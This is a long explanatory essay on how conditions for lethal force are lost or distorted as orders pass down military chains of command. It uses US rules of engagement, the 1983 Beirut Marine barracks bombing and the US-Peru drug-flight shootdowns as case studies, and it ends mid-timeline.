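# How Conditions for Lethal Force Change as Orders Pass Down a Chain of Command

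## What is an engagement condition and how does it reach the person who fires?

Military orders to use lethal force usually carry conditions on whom a soldier may attack, how sure the soldier must be, whose permission the soldier needs first, whom to spare and when the permission ends. Political leaders set some of these conditions. Generals, staff officers and unit commanders then add to them, tighten them and reword them before they reach the person with the weapon. Most modern militaries write the conditions down as rules of engagement, which Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) describes as official directives on when, where, how and against whom troops may use force.

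Take a made-up order. The captain of a ship at anchor tells a gun crew: "Until 0600, fire on any armed boat that crosses the buoy line, once two lookouts have seen its weapons and I have given permission. Do not fire on a boat that is picking up survivors." An engagement condition is a requirement of this kind, something that has to hold before anyone may use lethal force. It can have up to five parts, and this one has them all:

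- The trigger is the event or fact that raises the question of firing at all. Here an armed boat crosses the line.
- The standard of evidence is how sure the crew must be that the trigger has occurred, and on what basis. Two lookouts must have seen weapons, so a radar contact is not enough, and neither is one lookout.
- The release authority is the person entitled to permit this particular use of force, here the captain.
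- An exception takes some targets or circumstances out of the permission even though the trigger has occurred. The crew must spare the boat that is picking up survivors.
- The expiry is the point at which the permission lapses. It is a clock time here, but it can also be an event or a later order.

Parts of an order can be lost when someone repeats it. Suppose a petty officer passes the order to the next watch as "armed boats over the line, captain's permission, until 0600." The petty officer has misstated nothing but has left out the standard of evidence and the exception.

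### How US rules express the five parts

The American rules are the best documented. They start from a standing instruction signed in June 2005 by General Richard Myers, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer. Much of it is secret, but *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of the US Army's handbook on operational law, reprints the unclassified core, and the Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted version of the instruction after a freedom-of-information request.

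These standing rules allow lethal force by two routes. The first is self-defence, which requires a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or other people and property that it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force against them. Force that impedes the mission also counts as a hostile act, and a threat of such force counts as hostile intent. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, and people at any level may make the judgement, which is one reason lawyers and soldiers dispute how broadly to interpret hostile intent. The second route is a declaration by a competent authority that a force is hostile. US units may then attack members of that force because they belong to it, without waiting for them to do anything. The five parts of an engagement condition are quite different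 for each route.

| Part | Self-defence | Declared hostile force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent | Membership of the force |
| Standard of evidence | All facts and circumstances known at the time | Identification as part of that force |
| Release authority | The unit commander, and individuals unless the commander limits them | The authority that makes the declaration, then commanders within any added limits |
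| Exceptions | No force beyond what a decisive response requires | People who are surrendering, or out of the fight through wounds or sickness |
| Expiry | When the hostile act or intent stops | When a later order ends the authority |

Mark Nevitt, a former US Navy lawyer, made the same distinction on WBUR's *Is the U.S. fighting a war without rules?* (2026) when discussing the Iranian frigate *Dena*, which an American submarine sank in March 2026. He thought the attack was probably planned, and that the Secretary of Defense and the chairman would have handled it before the order went down to the submarine. When a ship comes under fire, however, its own commander can decide to shoot back.

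Positive identification is the usual name for a standard of evidence, the degree of certainty required that a target is one the rules allow troops to attack. US forces have often set it at "reasonable certainty". A textbook chapter from Cambridge University Press, also titled *Rules of Engagement*, gives the example of an infantryman in Afghanistan, who had to observe hostile intent or be the target of a hostile act before firing, and had to identify other targets positively. For aircraft, the standing rules list the means of identification, among them sight, radio contact, flight plans, electronic interrogation and track analysis. They also list reasons to hesitate before firing in self-defence: the aircraft may be civilian, carrying a defector, in distress or under the control of hijackers.

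Air defence crews may have very little time to go through such a list, so their commanders compress much of it into a single word, the weapons control status. Under "weapons hold" a crew fires only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight" it fires only at aircraft that it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" it may fire at any aircraft that it has not positively identified as friendly. Confusing "tight" with "free" when passing on the status therefore changes whether the crew may shoot down an unidentified aircraft. Phillips (1993), a Canadian naval lawyer, notes in the thesis *Rules of Engagement* that the US Army kept a second definition of rules of engagement for air defence. The 2005 instruction leaves a group of air defence measures to subordinate commanders, but the Department has blacked out their content.

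Release authority can move to another level of command while the target stays the same. Moving it to a lower level is delegation, and giving it in advance, for use if stated conditions arise, is predelegation. Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* reports that new rules early in President Trump's second term let senior officers strike targets with an official terrorist designation without asking the White House. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes an earlier process in which a single dissent along the way stopped the operation. The Yeshiva World's *COUNTDOWN TO CONFLICT*, relaying a May 2026 Fox News report that cited unnamed officials, describes a more recent delegation with a fairly exact trigger: US commanders in the Persian Gulf could strike if they saw Iranian missile launchers moving or missiles being loaded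 onto their rails. The decision to return to offensive operations reportedly remained with the president.

### From the Secretary of Defense to the pocket card

The Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules and the chairman issues them. Commanders then adapt them to an operation with supplemental measures, which are numbered provisions that permit or restrict a particular weapon, tactic or kind of action. The chairman's staff sends the rules for an operation to the combatant commander, the four-star officer in charge of a theatre such as the Middle East. The combatant commander adds measures and sends the full set to subordinate commanders or to a joint task force, whose commander adds more and distributes the rules to the troops.

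The Army's *Rules of Engagement* chapter describes a task force commander who receives the theatre rules and finds no restriction on unobserved indirect fire, which is artillery or mortar fire at a place that no observer can see. The commander wants a restriction, so the task force's message to the field includes one, and a notice of the change goes up to the Secretary. A gunner in that task force now works under a condition that neither the Secretary nor the theatre commander wrote.

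Subordinate commanders have more power to tighten the rules than to loosen them. The standing rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a measure restricts it or it needs approval from higher up. The Secretary controls measures 001 to 099 and combatant commanders control 100 to 199, and these generally permit something that would otherwise not be allowed. Measures from 200 upwards belong to subordinate commanders and, according to the Army chapter, only restrict. The instruction is inconsistent about this division, since its opening pages class everything from 100 to 599 as limits on force. Commanders at every level may tighten what the Secretary has approved, unless a superior has withheld that power, and they must notify the Secretary through the chairman as soon as practicable. Combatant commanders must also report the measures they adopt without needing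 the Secretary's approval. Nobody may remove a unit commander's right and duty to defend the unit, although that commander may limit how individual members defend themselves.

If conditions changed only through formal means, they would tend to become stricter as they passed down the chain, at least below the theatre commander. Any loosening at the lower levels has to happen informally, through a summary, a remark or a misreading, and the duty to notify does not cover those.

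This could happen at many levels. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* quotes Mark Martins, a retired brigadier general and military lawyer, on the standing rules going through "amplification at as many as nine subordinate levels of authority." The same article compares the soldier's rules to a Russian nesting doll, since each set should fit inside the one above. Few people in the chain can check whether it does, because the full appendix on rules of engagement is a mandatory part of operations orders only above brigade level. According to the Cambridge *Rules of Engagement* chapter, junior officers seldom see the full rules and troops never do. They get a distilled version, often on a pocket card.

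The card is a summary, and the Army's lawyers advise drafters to write it in short sentences and common words, with one idea per sentence, phrased as a command. Drafters should avoid qualifications or, where they cannot, put each one in its own sentence. The card should name any forces declared hostile, the people and property that soldiers may protect with deadly force, and what to do with detainees. It should also be unclassified, but the lawyers warn that some of these items may be classified, so drafters may have to leave things out for secrecy as well as for lack of space.

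This advice is sensible for someone who has to remember the rules under fire. But exceptions and standards of evidence are mostly qualifications, and a qualification in a separate sentence is easier to forget than one built into the command. The same lawyers concede that nobody will consult a card in a crisis and that a card cannot replace training. Such cards became an issue after the bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983.

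Commanders pass down their intent as well as rules. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Under the standing rules, commanders are to weigh it alongside the rules of engagement when deciding how to use force. The Army's lawyers want commanders to convey strategy and "battlefield philosophy" through the battle order and in person, and to keep them out of the rules altogether. Phillips quotes an example from before the 1991 Gulf War, when an Iraqi MiG-25 crossed some miles into Saudi Arabia and coalition aircraft locked on to it before it turned back. General Norman Schwarzkopf reminded the operations officer that nobody wanted to start the war over one aircraft, and asked for a careful review of the rules. No rule had changed yet, but a pilot who heard of that remark would probably have waited longer to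 fire the next time.

Guidance of this sort can also conflict. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised that the war with Iran would have "no stupid rules of engagement" (*Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do*). In June, the admiral commanding US forces in the Middle East wrote to subordinate commanders about protecting civilians, in what a spokesman called a general reminder (Breaking Defense, *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*, 2026). A lieutenant who heard both would have to work out what they meant for the card.

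### Orders, reports and requests

A relay is the passing of an order, or of a report that an order depends on, from one level or unit to the next. Engagement conditions rely on three kinds of relay, and the captain's order needs at least two of them. The order goes down to the crew, and the lookouts' report that they have seen weapons goes up. If the crew must ask permission to fire, the request goes up and the answer comes back down.

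The 2005 instruction includes sample messages showing how an order is passed down. In the first, a theatre command tells a task force to stay neutral in a border conflict between two allies, Purple and Yellow, and to keep 50 nautical miles off both coasts. The restriction has no end date, so it applies until a second message cancels it after the fighting has died down. The second message repeats the old wording, "remain outside 50 nm", and only its place in the fourth paragraph, which lists cancelled measures, marks it as cancelled. The drafters evidently saw that this could be misread, because the remarks at the end explain in plain words that ships no longer need to keep the distance. A ship that missed the second message would go on obeying the cancelled restriction. Both messages have serial numbers and call for an acknowledgement, which guards against lost messages. To guard against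 misunderstood ones, armies use the backbrief, in which a subordinate explains to the superior, before acting, how he or she will carry out the order. Cards can also go out of date, so the Army's lawyers suggest printing an "as of" date on each one, or changing the colour of the card and destroying the old stock.

A gun crew that asks to fire under existing rules may need an answer in seconds. A commander who finds the rules unclear or too restrictive can instead ask for different ones, and that request goes up through each headquarters until it reaches someone with the power to approve it. Any headquarters along the way can reject the request, so the person who could have approved it may never see it. Sometimes the answer is that the existing rules already allow what the unit wants, which means the unit had been following a stricter condition than anyone had imposed.

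A condition can degrade by becoming too loose or too strict. It is too loose when the version at the bottom permits force that the version at the top would forbid, and too strict when it forbids force that commanders at the top meant to allow. A unit that misses a message may fail either way, by acting on a permission that has ended or obeying a restriction that has ended. Phillips illustrates the two failures with two American warships. In 1987 the USS *Stark* did not fire on an Iraqi aircraft, and the aircraft's missiles killed 37 of the ship's crew. The following year the USS *Vincennes* fired at what its crew took for an attacking fighter and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board.

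## Can an order passed on word for word still change its meaning?

A condition can become stricter with no change in its wording if people at different levels of command read it differently and never find out. This happened to the US Marines in Beirut in 1982 and 1983. On 23 October 1983 a suicide bomber drove a truck into their compound at the city's airport, past sentries with unloaded rifles, and killed 241 American servicemen. The DOD Commission (1983), usually called the Long Commission after its chairman, retired admiral Robert Long, investigated the attack for the Secretary of Defense. It interviewed more than 125 people and reviewed documents from every level of the operational chain. It found that senior headquarters believed the Marines had for over a year had the authority to stop such a vehicle by force, while the commander ashore believed they did not.

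The Marines had landed in September 1982 as part of a multinational force with French, Italian and later British contingents, to help the Lebanese government regain control of its capital. Orders went from President Reagan to the Secretary of Defense, then through the Joint Chiefs of Staff, European Command, US Naval Forces Europe, the Sixth Fleet, an amphibious task force off the coast and the Marine unit ashore to its infantry battalion. After those eight relays, orders still had to pass from the battalion commander through the guard's officers, sergeants and corporals to reach a sentry.

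### What "presence" meant

In their order of 23 September 1982, the Joint Chiefs gave US forces the mission of establishing "an environment which will permit the Lebanese Armed Forces to carry out their responsibilities". The forces would do this "as part of a multinational force presence", by occupying and securing positions along a line. European Command had suggested the wording about positions along a line so that nobody would think the Marines were responsible for the security of an area. Two days later the Joint Chiefs softened European Command's plan, so that the Marines would help the Lebanese army to "deter" the passage of hostile armed groups rather than "deny" it.

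European Command passed on the mission statement essentially unchanged, and the headquarters below it added only operational details such as positions and landing plans. By May 1983, formal directives had amended the statement four times without explaining what a presence was. The amendments corrected an estimate of Israeli troop numbers, defined the line, and added patrols in East Beirut and guard duty at the US embassy.

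The Marine commanders took it to mean that their troops should be visible but not seem threatening, and they weighed new security measures against that aim. One unit's operations officer considered the mission 80 percent political and 20 percent military, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in Lebanon, 1982-1984*. The first unit ashore had also reworded its task slightly. The Joint Chiefs' order had used "presence" to describe the force itself, but in the Marine Corps account the unit's mission was to provide "a presence in Beirut", which would in turn help to bring stability.

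People also disagreed about the Marines' duty at the airport. Every level of the military chain understood that the Marines were not responsible for its security. But the US ambassador wanted it open as a sign of Lebanese sovereignty, and every Marine commander whom the DOD Commission interviewed felt some duty to keep it open. Four days after the bombing, Reagan said on television that part of the Marines' task was "to guard that airport". Keeping the airport open affected how a sentry could behave. About 3,000 vehicles a day drove to and from the area, and large trucks often stayed overnight for construction work, so a truck near the compound was nothing unusual.

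The inquiry put much of the blame on the lack of detail. The headquarters passed the mission statement down with little amplification, which hid their different understandings of it. More detail would have helped the Marines and alerted their superiors to the disagreement. This seems right to me as a general point about relayed orders. Even a poor paraphrase gives some evidence of how a person understood an order, which a word-for-word copy does not. This is the idea behind the backbrief.

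"Presence" may not have had one agreed meaning at the top. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 080*, the Joint Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense opposed the mission, and there was no consensus in Washington about what it was. The DOD Commission did not question the political decision to send the Marines, so its account may understate how much of the vagueness began with that decision. The word may have passed unchanged through every level of command partly because people who disagreed about the mission could all accept it.

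### The Blue Card and the White Card

The rules of engagement had a similar history, but they affected the sentries more directly. Under the rules that European Command issued on 24 September 1982, Marines could use force only to defend themselves or Lebanese troops operating with them. They were to tell intruders to leave, report those who refused and wait for guidance. A hostile act meant an attack with a weapon, such as firing a rifle or launching a rocket. The Joint Chiefs' guidance also allowed self-defence against a "hostile threat", but nobody defined the term. The driver of a truck bomb fires nothing before the bomb goes off, so a sentry's authority to shoot at the driver depended largely on the undefined term.

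On 18 April 1983 a vehicle bomb destroyed the US embassy in Beirut and killed more than 60 people. The diplomats moved to the British embassy and a nearby building, and Marines went to guard them. On 1 May the Marine commander asked for specific rules for responding to attacks on these buildings by vehicle or on foot. On 7 May European Command issued rules that defined any attempt to breach a barrier on the approaches as a hostile act. The Marine unit printed these rules on a Blue Card for the embassy guards and gave everyone else a White Card.

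| | Blue Card (embassy guards) | White Card (all other Marines) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Magazine | Loaded and in the rifle on post | Loaded and in the rifle on post |
| Round in the chamber | Only when intending to fire | Only on an officer's order or in immediate self-defence |
| Grounds for firing | Shots at the embassy, its staff, its vehicles or the sentries, or the crossing of a barricade | Immediate self-defence; return fire only at a distinct target |
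| Vehicle that crosses a barricade | Fire to disable it, then at the occupants if it does not stop | No rule |
| Outside help | No rule | Call local forces to assist in all self-defence |

The White Card's ten rules were almost the same as those on a February 1983 card reprinted in the U.S. Marine Corps history. The airport Marines' written rules therefore did not become stricter in May, but they now looked stricter beside the embassy guards' card. If embassy guards needed a special rule before they could fire at a vehicle crossing a barrier, it was reasonable to infer that Marines without that rule were not allowed to.

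European Command had a different reason for the special rule, which was that guarding an embassy went beyond the force's own self-defence and so required extra authority. The Marines at the airport could already protect themselves under the 1982 rules. Both readings make sense, but neither side seems to have explained its own to the other before the attack. The DOD Commission thought European Command should have explicitly extended the May rules to the whole force. It also concluded that having two cards encouraged Marines to think the terrorist threat was smaller at the airport than at the embassy.

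At two in the morning on 28 April, a car tried to run the checkpoint at the British embassy, and shots forced it off the road. The U.S. Marine Corps history describes this as a test of the new rules, but European Command did not issue its version until nine days later. The unit may have written its own rules first, or the guards may have acted on the old rules much as European Command understood them.

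The condition became stricter again at the airport, where a local order went beyond the card. The White Card required a loaded magazine in the rifle, but Colonel Timothy Geraghty, who took command of the Marines ashore at the end of May, ordered the sentries on four interior posts to keep their magazines out. He wanted to prevent an accidental shot from injuring a civilian. Every Marine the inquiry interviewed worried about this restriction, and the sentries from posts 6 and 7 were the most outspoken. Their guard instructions covered how to search vehicles at the gates but not what to do if one broke through the perimeter.

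### The attack and the messages that followed

At about five in the morning on 23 October, the sentry on post 6 saw a yellow Mercedes truck circle the car park south of the battalion headquarters and leave. It did not stop, so nobody reported it. At 6:22 a similar truck accelerated across the car park, drove over the barbed wire and passed between posts 6 and 7. The sentry on post 7 realised it was a bomb. He put in a magazine, chambered a round and took aim, but by then the truck was inside the building. It crushed the sergeant of the guard's booth, stopped in the lobby and exploded a second or two later, with the force of more than 12,000 pounds of TNT.

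The American Legion's *They Came in Peace* repeats an account in which one Marine fired at least five rounds. The DOD Commission relied on five eyewitnesses and found that the truck passed the two posts without anyone firing at it.

Late that day, the task force commander offshore asked for permission to fire on any civilian vehicle that approached Marine positions at high speed and ignored signals to stop. European Command replied on 25 October that the existing rules on self-protection already allowed this. The next day, Naval Forces Europe approved the request anyway. On 26 November, the Sixth Fleet proposed a rule allowing prompt, forceful action against any unauthorised attempt to enter a Marine area. Both higher headquarters answered that the Marines already had this authority, but European Command agreed to write specific rules.

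The DOD Commission concluded from the messages that European Command and Naval Forces Europe really did disagree with the Sixth Fleet's subordinates, though the fleet's commander may only have wanted the authority in writing. A request of this kind before the attack would probably have exposed the disagreement. The request of 1 May came close, but it concerned only the embassy buildings, so the answer did too.

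### Would clearer rules have stopped the truck?

Clearer rules might have saved lives, but they would probably not have prevented a disaster. Geraghty's order about magazines was a local decision, and a clear rule about vehicles would not by itself have reversed it. But a commander who expected sentries to stop trucks would have had a strong reason to let them load. With a magazine in his rifle, the sentry on post 7 could perhaps have fired a few rounds. Witnesses put the truck's speed at over 35 miles an hour, fast enough to cover 330 feet in less than seven seconds, and no post had an anti-tank weapon.

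The DOD Commission judged that if the truck had exploded on the roadway, some 330 feet from the building, it would probably still have caused major damage and significant casualties. But fewer people might well have died if the driver had been shot dead before he reached the lobby, because the covered courtyard confined the blast and made it much more destructive, and the building collapsed on the people inside.

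Much else had gone wrong. About 350 people, roughly a quarter of the battalion, lived or worked in and around that one building. The building had protected them well against shells and rockets, which their commanders considered the greater danger. The Marines had received over 100 warnings of car bombs since May, none specific enough to act on. The FBI's report on the embassy bomb, which explained how gas bottles had multiplied its force, did not reach Geraghty before the attack. The guard was not following the published alert procedures, and the inquiry could not determine whether following them would have helped.

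Superiors did not check the defences either. Many officers in the chain thought it improper to tell the commander ashore how to protect his force, and none of their visits led to a recommendation for better security. Time's *The Marines draw heavy fire for laxity in the Beirut bombing* reported that a House subcommittee accused the whole chain of "very serious errors in judgment". A similar truck bomb hit the French headquarters at almost the same time, and the French did not carry White Cards. That is only weak evidence against blaming the American rules, since French sentries may have had restrictive rules of their own.

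### Did the chain of command reverse a presidential order?

Some later accounts make a stronger claim. According to the blog post *October 23, 1983* (2008), Reagan had loosened the rules several weeks before the attack, but the "intent was reversed" on the way down and the Marines thought they had to stay in a peacetime mode. The post quotes the 1988 memoir of John Lehman, Secretary of the Navy at the time of the attack, but "reversed" is stronger than Lehman's own wording. He traced a directive of 12 September through more than a dozen commands and staffs, and wrote that the chain "simply neutralized" it by later reminding the Marines that their mission and rules had not changed.

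The orders are now public. The White House's *Strategy for Lebanon* (1983), a directive of 10 September, called for "aggressive self-defense against hostile or provocative acts from any quarter". An addendum the next day authorised naval gunfire and, if necessary, air strikes to help the Lebanese army hold Suq-al-Gharb, a town on the high ground above the airport. The US ground commander first had to judge that the town was about to fall to an attack involving non-Lebanese forces, and the Lebanese government had to ask for help.

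European Command passed this authority down on 12 September, in the same message that said the mission and rules were unchanged. That statement agreed with the decision in Washington, which treated fire support for the town as self-defence under the existing rules. The DOD Commission's summary of the message does not mention the need for a Lebanese request, but the trigger and the ground commander's role were passed down unchanged. The chain of command carried out the order on 19 September, when US destroyers fired in support of the town's defenders.

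Lehman's complaint is stronger against the general phrase about aggressive self-defence. That phrase could have led to new rules for the sentries, and the inquiry found no evidence that the Marines received suitable guidance as Beirut grew more hostile. Yet observers at the time connected the phrase with ships and aircraft. The Institute for Palestine Studies' *Monday, September 12, 1983* records it as including pre-emptive air and naval strikes. The White House's *Lebanon* (1983), a directive issued on 5 December, six weeks after the bombing, was more explicit and called for rules that would provide effective self-defence against "the range of foreseeable threats".

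## How do required safeguards drop out of a procedure over time?

From March 1995 to April 2001, the United States and Peru ran a joint programme against drug flights under a president's rules. American and Peruvian officers repeatedly rewrote the local version of those rules, and one of the required safeguards dropped out. Peruvian fighters shot down 15 civilian aircraft with American help, and the last of these was carrying a family of Baptist missionaries. The crews did not complete all the required steps in any of these cases.

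In the early 1990s, smugglers used small planes to take semi-refined cocaine from Peru to Colombia. Peru's fighters had no radar and could find these planes only by sight, so CIA tracker aircraft located suspect planes and guided the fighters to them. A Peruvian officer rode in the tracker and passed messages between his commanders on the ground and the fighter. Official papers call him the host nation rider, but this section calls him the relay officer.

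### The steps that Washington required

Destroying a civil aircraft in flight is a crime under US law. In 1994 government lawyers warned that Americans who helped Peru do it could face prosecution, and the help stopped. Congress then granted immunity on two conditions. The plane had to be reasonably suspected of being mainly engaged in drug trafficking, and the president had to determine that the threat to Peru justified the policy and that Peru had procedures to protect innocent people. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on a Review of United States Assistance to Peruvian Counter-Drug Air* (2001), senators said in debate that the procedures should include visual signals and warning shots.

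President Clinton signed the determination in December 1994. An attached memorandum set out the procedure, which the CIA Inspector General's *Procedures Used in Narcotics Airbridge Denial Program in Peru, 1995-2001* (2008) reprints:

1. Controllers check the plane against filed flight plans and try to reach it by radio. If they cannot establish that it is innocent, a fighter takes off to look at it and check its registration.
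2. The fighter pilot calls the plane by radio and, if necessary, tells it to land.
3. If radio contact is impossible, the pilot "must" use internationally recognised visual signals. The usual one is to fly in front of the plane and rock the wings, which means "follow me".
4. If the plane ignores the signals, the pilot may fire warning shots, but only with permission from the general commanding Peru's Sixth Territorial Air Region or, in his absence, his chief of staff.
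5. If it ignores the warning shots, the pilot needs a second permission from the same person to fire at the plane and disable it.
6. If it still does not obey, the general may order the pilot to shoot it down. Whoever takes the final decision must verify that the crews have completed all the earlier steps.

The radio calls, signals and warning shots gave an innocent pilot a chance to land. They also produced evidence, since a pilot who ignores several clear warnings is more likely to be a smuggler than one who has received none. A crew that skipped them therefore also lowered the standard of evidence.

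American personnel had to monitor compliance and report any irregularity immediately. If the procedures were not working, the US government would reconsider whether Peru's safeguards were good enough.

### How visual signals disappeared from the text

Early in 1995, American and Peruvian personnel turned the memorandum into step-by-step instructions. Participants said they wrote a new version each year, when a new general took command, and destroyed the old one to prevent confusion. US Army lawyers give similar advice about out-of-date pocket cards. But destroying the old text made it harder for a newcomer to notice that a safeguard was missing.

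The CIA Inspector General could find only three versions of the procedure, one from 1997 and two from 1999, and none required visual signals. The 1997 version mentioned international standards in its introduction but left the signals out of the steps. An American pilot said the drafters had dropped the signals in late 1996 because the Peruvians considered them too dangerous, and that all the crews knew this. After a tracker aircraft and a fighter touched in mid-air during an exercise in February 1999, new instructions in March introduced a safer way to guide the fighter to its target. The CIA officer who signed those instructions later said he had not noticed that they omitted the signals. His successor signed the October version, which also omitted them.

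By then the crews divided an interception into three phases: radio calls, warning shots and shooting. Phase I had originally also included visual signals. After these were dropped, a crew could report completing Phase I without giving them, and a reader in Washington who knew only the memorandum would assume that the pilot had given them. In July 2000 a programme manager reported that the crews had carried out the "three phases". He later explained that he did not mean they had given visual signals.

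Pilots were skipping the visual signals before the written procedure left them out. The U.S. Department of State's *Peru Investigation Report* (2001), the product of a joint inquiry with Peru, dates the decline in their use to the late 1990s and connects it with the collision. But the CIA Inspector General found no visual signals even in the first shootdown, in May 1995, and no Peruvian pilot the investigators interviewed had performed them in any of his shootdowns. The Inspector General's evidence is stronger, because the joint team had about three months and no authority to take sworn testimony or examine misconduct, and there is no sign that the CIA shared what its own internal reviewers had found on the videotapes. The drafters seem to have written down what pilots were already doing. This still did harm, because it turned a violation into the official procedure. One American officer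 in charge at the air base, who arrived after the change, said he had thought the signals were optional.

The pilots had practical reasons for skipping the signals. Smugglers flew at treetop height, signalling at night was dangerous, and the time it took might let the target escape. A CIA officer who helped write the first instructions said that a pilot who could not signal had to break off the interception, but the crews told investigators that they had never heard of this rule. The memorandum made the signals compulsory but gave no instructions for when they were impossible, so the crews went on to the next step.

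CIA lawyers later made the better argument that a pilot who takes evasive action has evidently seen the fighter and does not need a signal. But the memorandum made no exception for evasion, and investigators who watched the tapes saw clear attempts to evade in only three of the 15 cases, though officers had reported evasion in eight. People in the programme variously took evasion to mean turning, climbing, descending, speeding up, slowing down or even holding a steady course. Eleven of the 15 shootdowns took place by day, one in the early evening and three at night, yet many people in the programme also defended the missing signals by saying that most had happened at night.

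### What the tapes showed

The Department of Justice asked the CIA Inspector General to join a criminal investigation in December 2001. The team collected more than 250,000 pages of documents and held more than 210 interviews, some with the same people. It questioned 24 Peruvian Air Force officers, whereas Peru had refused to let the Senate committee's staff question the relay officer, the fighter pilots or the general. The trackers had recorded their radio traffic and infrared video, so investigators could time each step to the second. They had recordings of 14 shootdowns, one with sound only, and relied on cables and interviews for the one other shootdown.

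| Safeguard | Shootdowns in which it failed, out of 15 |
| --- | --- |
| Identifying the plane as a suspected trafficker | 9 |
| Visual signals | 15 |
| Warning shots | 9 |
| Peruvian approvals, given in the right order | 14 |
| Enough time for the steps and for a response | 10 |

The figure for visual signals is the best supported. The tapes, the pilots' statements and the written instructions all support it, although a few airmen claimed to have signalled on particular flights. A Marine fighter pilot who examined eight of the tapes for the Justice Department never saw the fighter move ahead of its target's wings, which it must do to give the signals. The identification figure may be slightly too low, because the main text counts eight earlier cases but a footnote lists nine.

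The count for warning shots is less certain. Investigators often inferred there were none because no tracer rounds appeared on the tape and nobody in the tracker aircraft mentioned seeing any. But Peru's old tracer ammunition often failed to light or burned out early, and on 4 August 1997 the pilots said they had fired a short burst from behind the plane. Even if the fighter fired such shots, the target's pilot probably would not have seen them, so they would have been of little use as a warning.

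American pilots thought the full procedure took five to ten minutes, plus time for the intercepted pilot to respond. In six of the first 14 shootdowns, less than two minutes passed between the first warning and permission to fire. On 4 August 1997, the gap was 36 seconds. On 21 July 1995, the command post gave the relay officer permission before the fighter had reached the target, and the relay officer ordered the fighter to shoot 71 seconds after the first radio warning on the tape. A week earlier, a fighter shot down a plane that had turned on all its lights after a radio warning, although flashing lights are a recognised way of acknowledging an interception.

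Some commanders tried to keep the safeguards. On 12 October 1997 the command post told the relay officer that the fighter should try to pass the plane at least twice and exhaust every measure in the first two phases. The relay officer told the fighter to "approach and try to warn" it, so the instruction to pass, which was the closest thing to a visual signal, was lost in a single relay. When a colonel approved the shooting, another order from the ground overruled him and required the fighter to repeat the warning shots. The relay officer exclaimed "Damn!" and later complained that they were about to lose the target. The tape shows the fighter behind the plane throughout, and final permission came a few minutes later.

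These figures cover only flights that ended in a shootdown, so they exclude any pilot who saw a signal and landed safely. By the U.S. Department of State's count, Peru had shot or forced down more than 38 aircraft since March 1995, and it checked and released hundreds a year. The figures don't measure how often crews skipped a step across all interceptions, which was probably less often than in the shootdowns. Five civilian pilots told the joint team about 13 encounters. In one, a fighter approached, communicated by radio and visually, and let the pilot fly on. But the written instructions applied to every interception, and they had left out visual signals since 1997.

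The joint team also knew of no earlier case of mistaken identity, but this is limited reassurance because crews had so often failed to identify the plane. The officer in charge during a November 1995 shootdown told investigators he could not say for certain whether the target had been carrying drugs.

### Reports of full compliance

After each shootdown, the CIA officer in charge at the air base debriefed the crews, watched the tape with them and wrote a report. Other CIA officers in Peru reviewed the tape and sent a cable to headquarters, which used it to inform Congress. In the cable on the first shootdown, the officers wrote that the fighter had made a "by-the-book" effort. Over six years, the officers in Peru reported violations in only one of the 15 cases.

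Claims sometimes became stronger as reports passed upward. Headquarters told Congress that the Peruvians had fully followed all established warning protocols in the shootdown of 13 November 1995, although neither of the two cables about it contained a claim that they had followed every procedure. In other cases the error was already in the cable. In the account of 21 July 1995, the warning shots came seven minutes after the first attempt at radio contact, but on the tape the order to fire them came 49 seconds after the radio warning.

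Some cables contained enough detail to disprove the claim of compliance. One recorded the first radio call at 16:41 and the target's fuel tank bursting at 16:43. After the 36-second case, headquarters asked about permissions, the radio frequency and the warning steps. The office in Peru replied that everyone there rigorously enforced the procedures, and headquarters thanked it for the clarification.

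The one exception came two weeks later, on 17 August 1997, when the general, whom CIA officers suspected of working with traffickers, told the relay officer to "neutralize" a plane. The relay officer said he asked what this meant and understood the answer as permission to shoot. The American officer in charge reported that the general had refused permission for radio calls and warning shots and had told the relay officer to neutralize the plane after it landed. By this account, the relay officer himself decided to destroy the plane, although he knew he had no permission. The fighter shot it down without warning.

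This time the CIA told Congress and sent a team to Peru. The team's report called the incident the only known deviation in the programme's history and described the local procedures as more stringent than the president's, even though those procedures no longer included visual signals. The US embassy set up a panel to review future shootdowns. Two more shootdowns followed in October, with many of the same violations. The CIA's first reports on both said the crews had followed the procedures "to the letter". The panel endorsed the first of them. A drug enforcement officer who attended the panel's review of the July 2000 shootdown recalled that its members were interested only in seeing the plane explode.

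Officers knew that reporting violations would oblige Washington to reconsider the programme, which the CIA then regarded as a great success, and several thought this might end it. The duty to report, which was supposed to protect the other safeguards, therefore gave them a strong interest in finding nothing wrong. Senior officials and lawyers meanwhile relied on the cables. The desk officer who drafted the letter to Congress about the October cases had not watched the tapes and told investigators that he "hoped" he was not the only person responsible for reviewing them.

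A general statement of compliance also made the omissions easy to hide. If each cable had listed the six steps from the 1994 memorandum with the time of each, an officer would have had to invent a time for the visual signals or leave that entry blank.

### 20 April 2001

Kevin Donaldson, a missionary pilot, had flown James and Veronica Bowers and their two children to the border with Brazil and Colombia to get a visa for their baby, Charity. He had filed a flight plan for the outward trip. On the way home he took off without reporting to air traffic control, so there was no active plan for his floatplane, registration OB-1408. He was listening only to his high-frequency radio, while the interceptors would call on VHF. This timeline draws on the accounts of the U.S. Department of State and the CIA Inspector General:

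- 9:40: The tracker's radar detected the floatplane near the Brazilian border. The American pilot stayed too far behind to read its registration, for fear that it would flee.
- About 10:00: The Peruvian command post at Pucallpa found no flight plan. Staff at an air base in Iquitos knew that OB-1408 had spent the night near the border and wanted to make sure that nobody mistook it for a smuggler. The Iquitos tower told them that it was still there, and they did not pass this on to Pucallpa.
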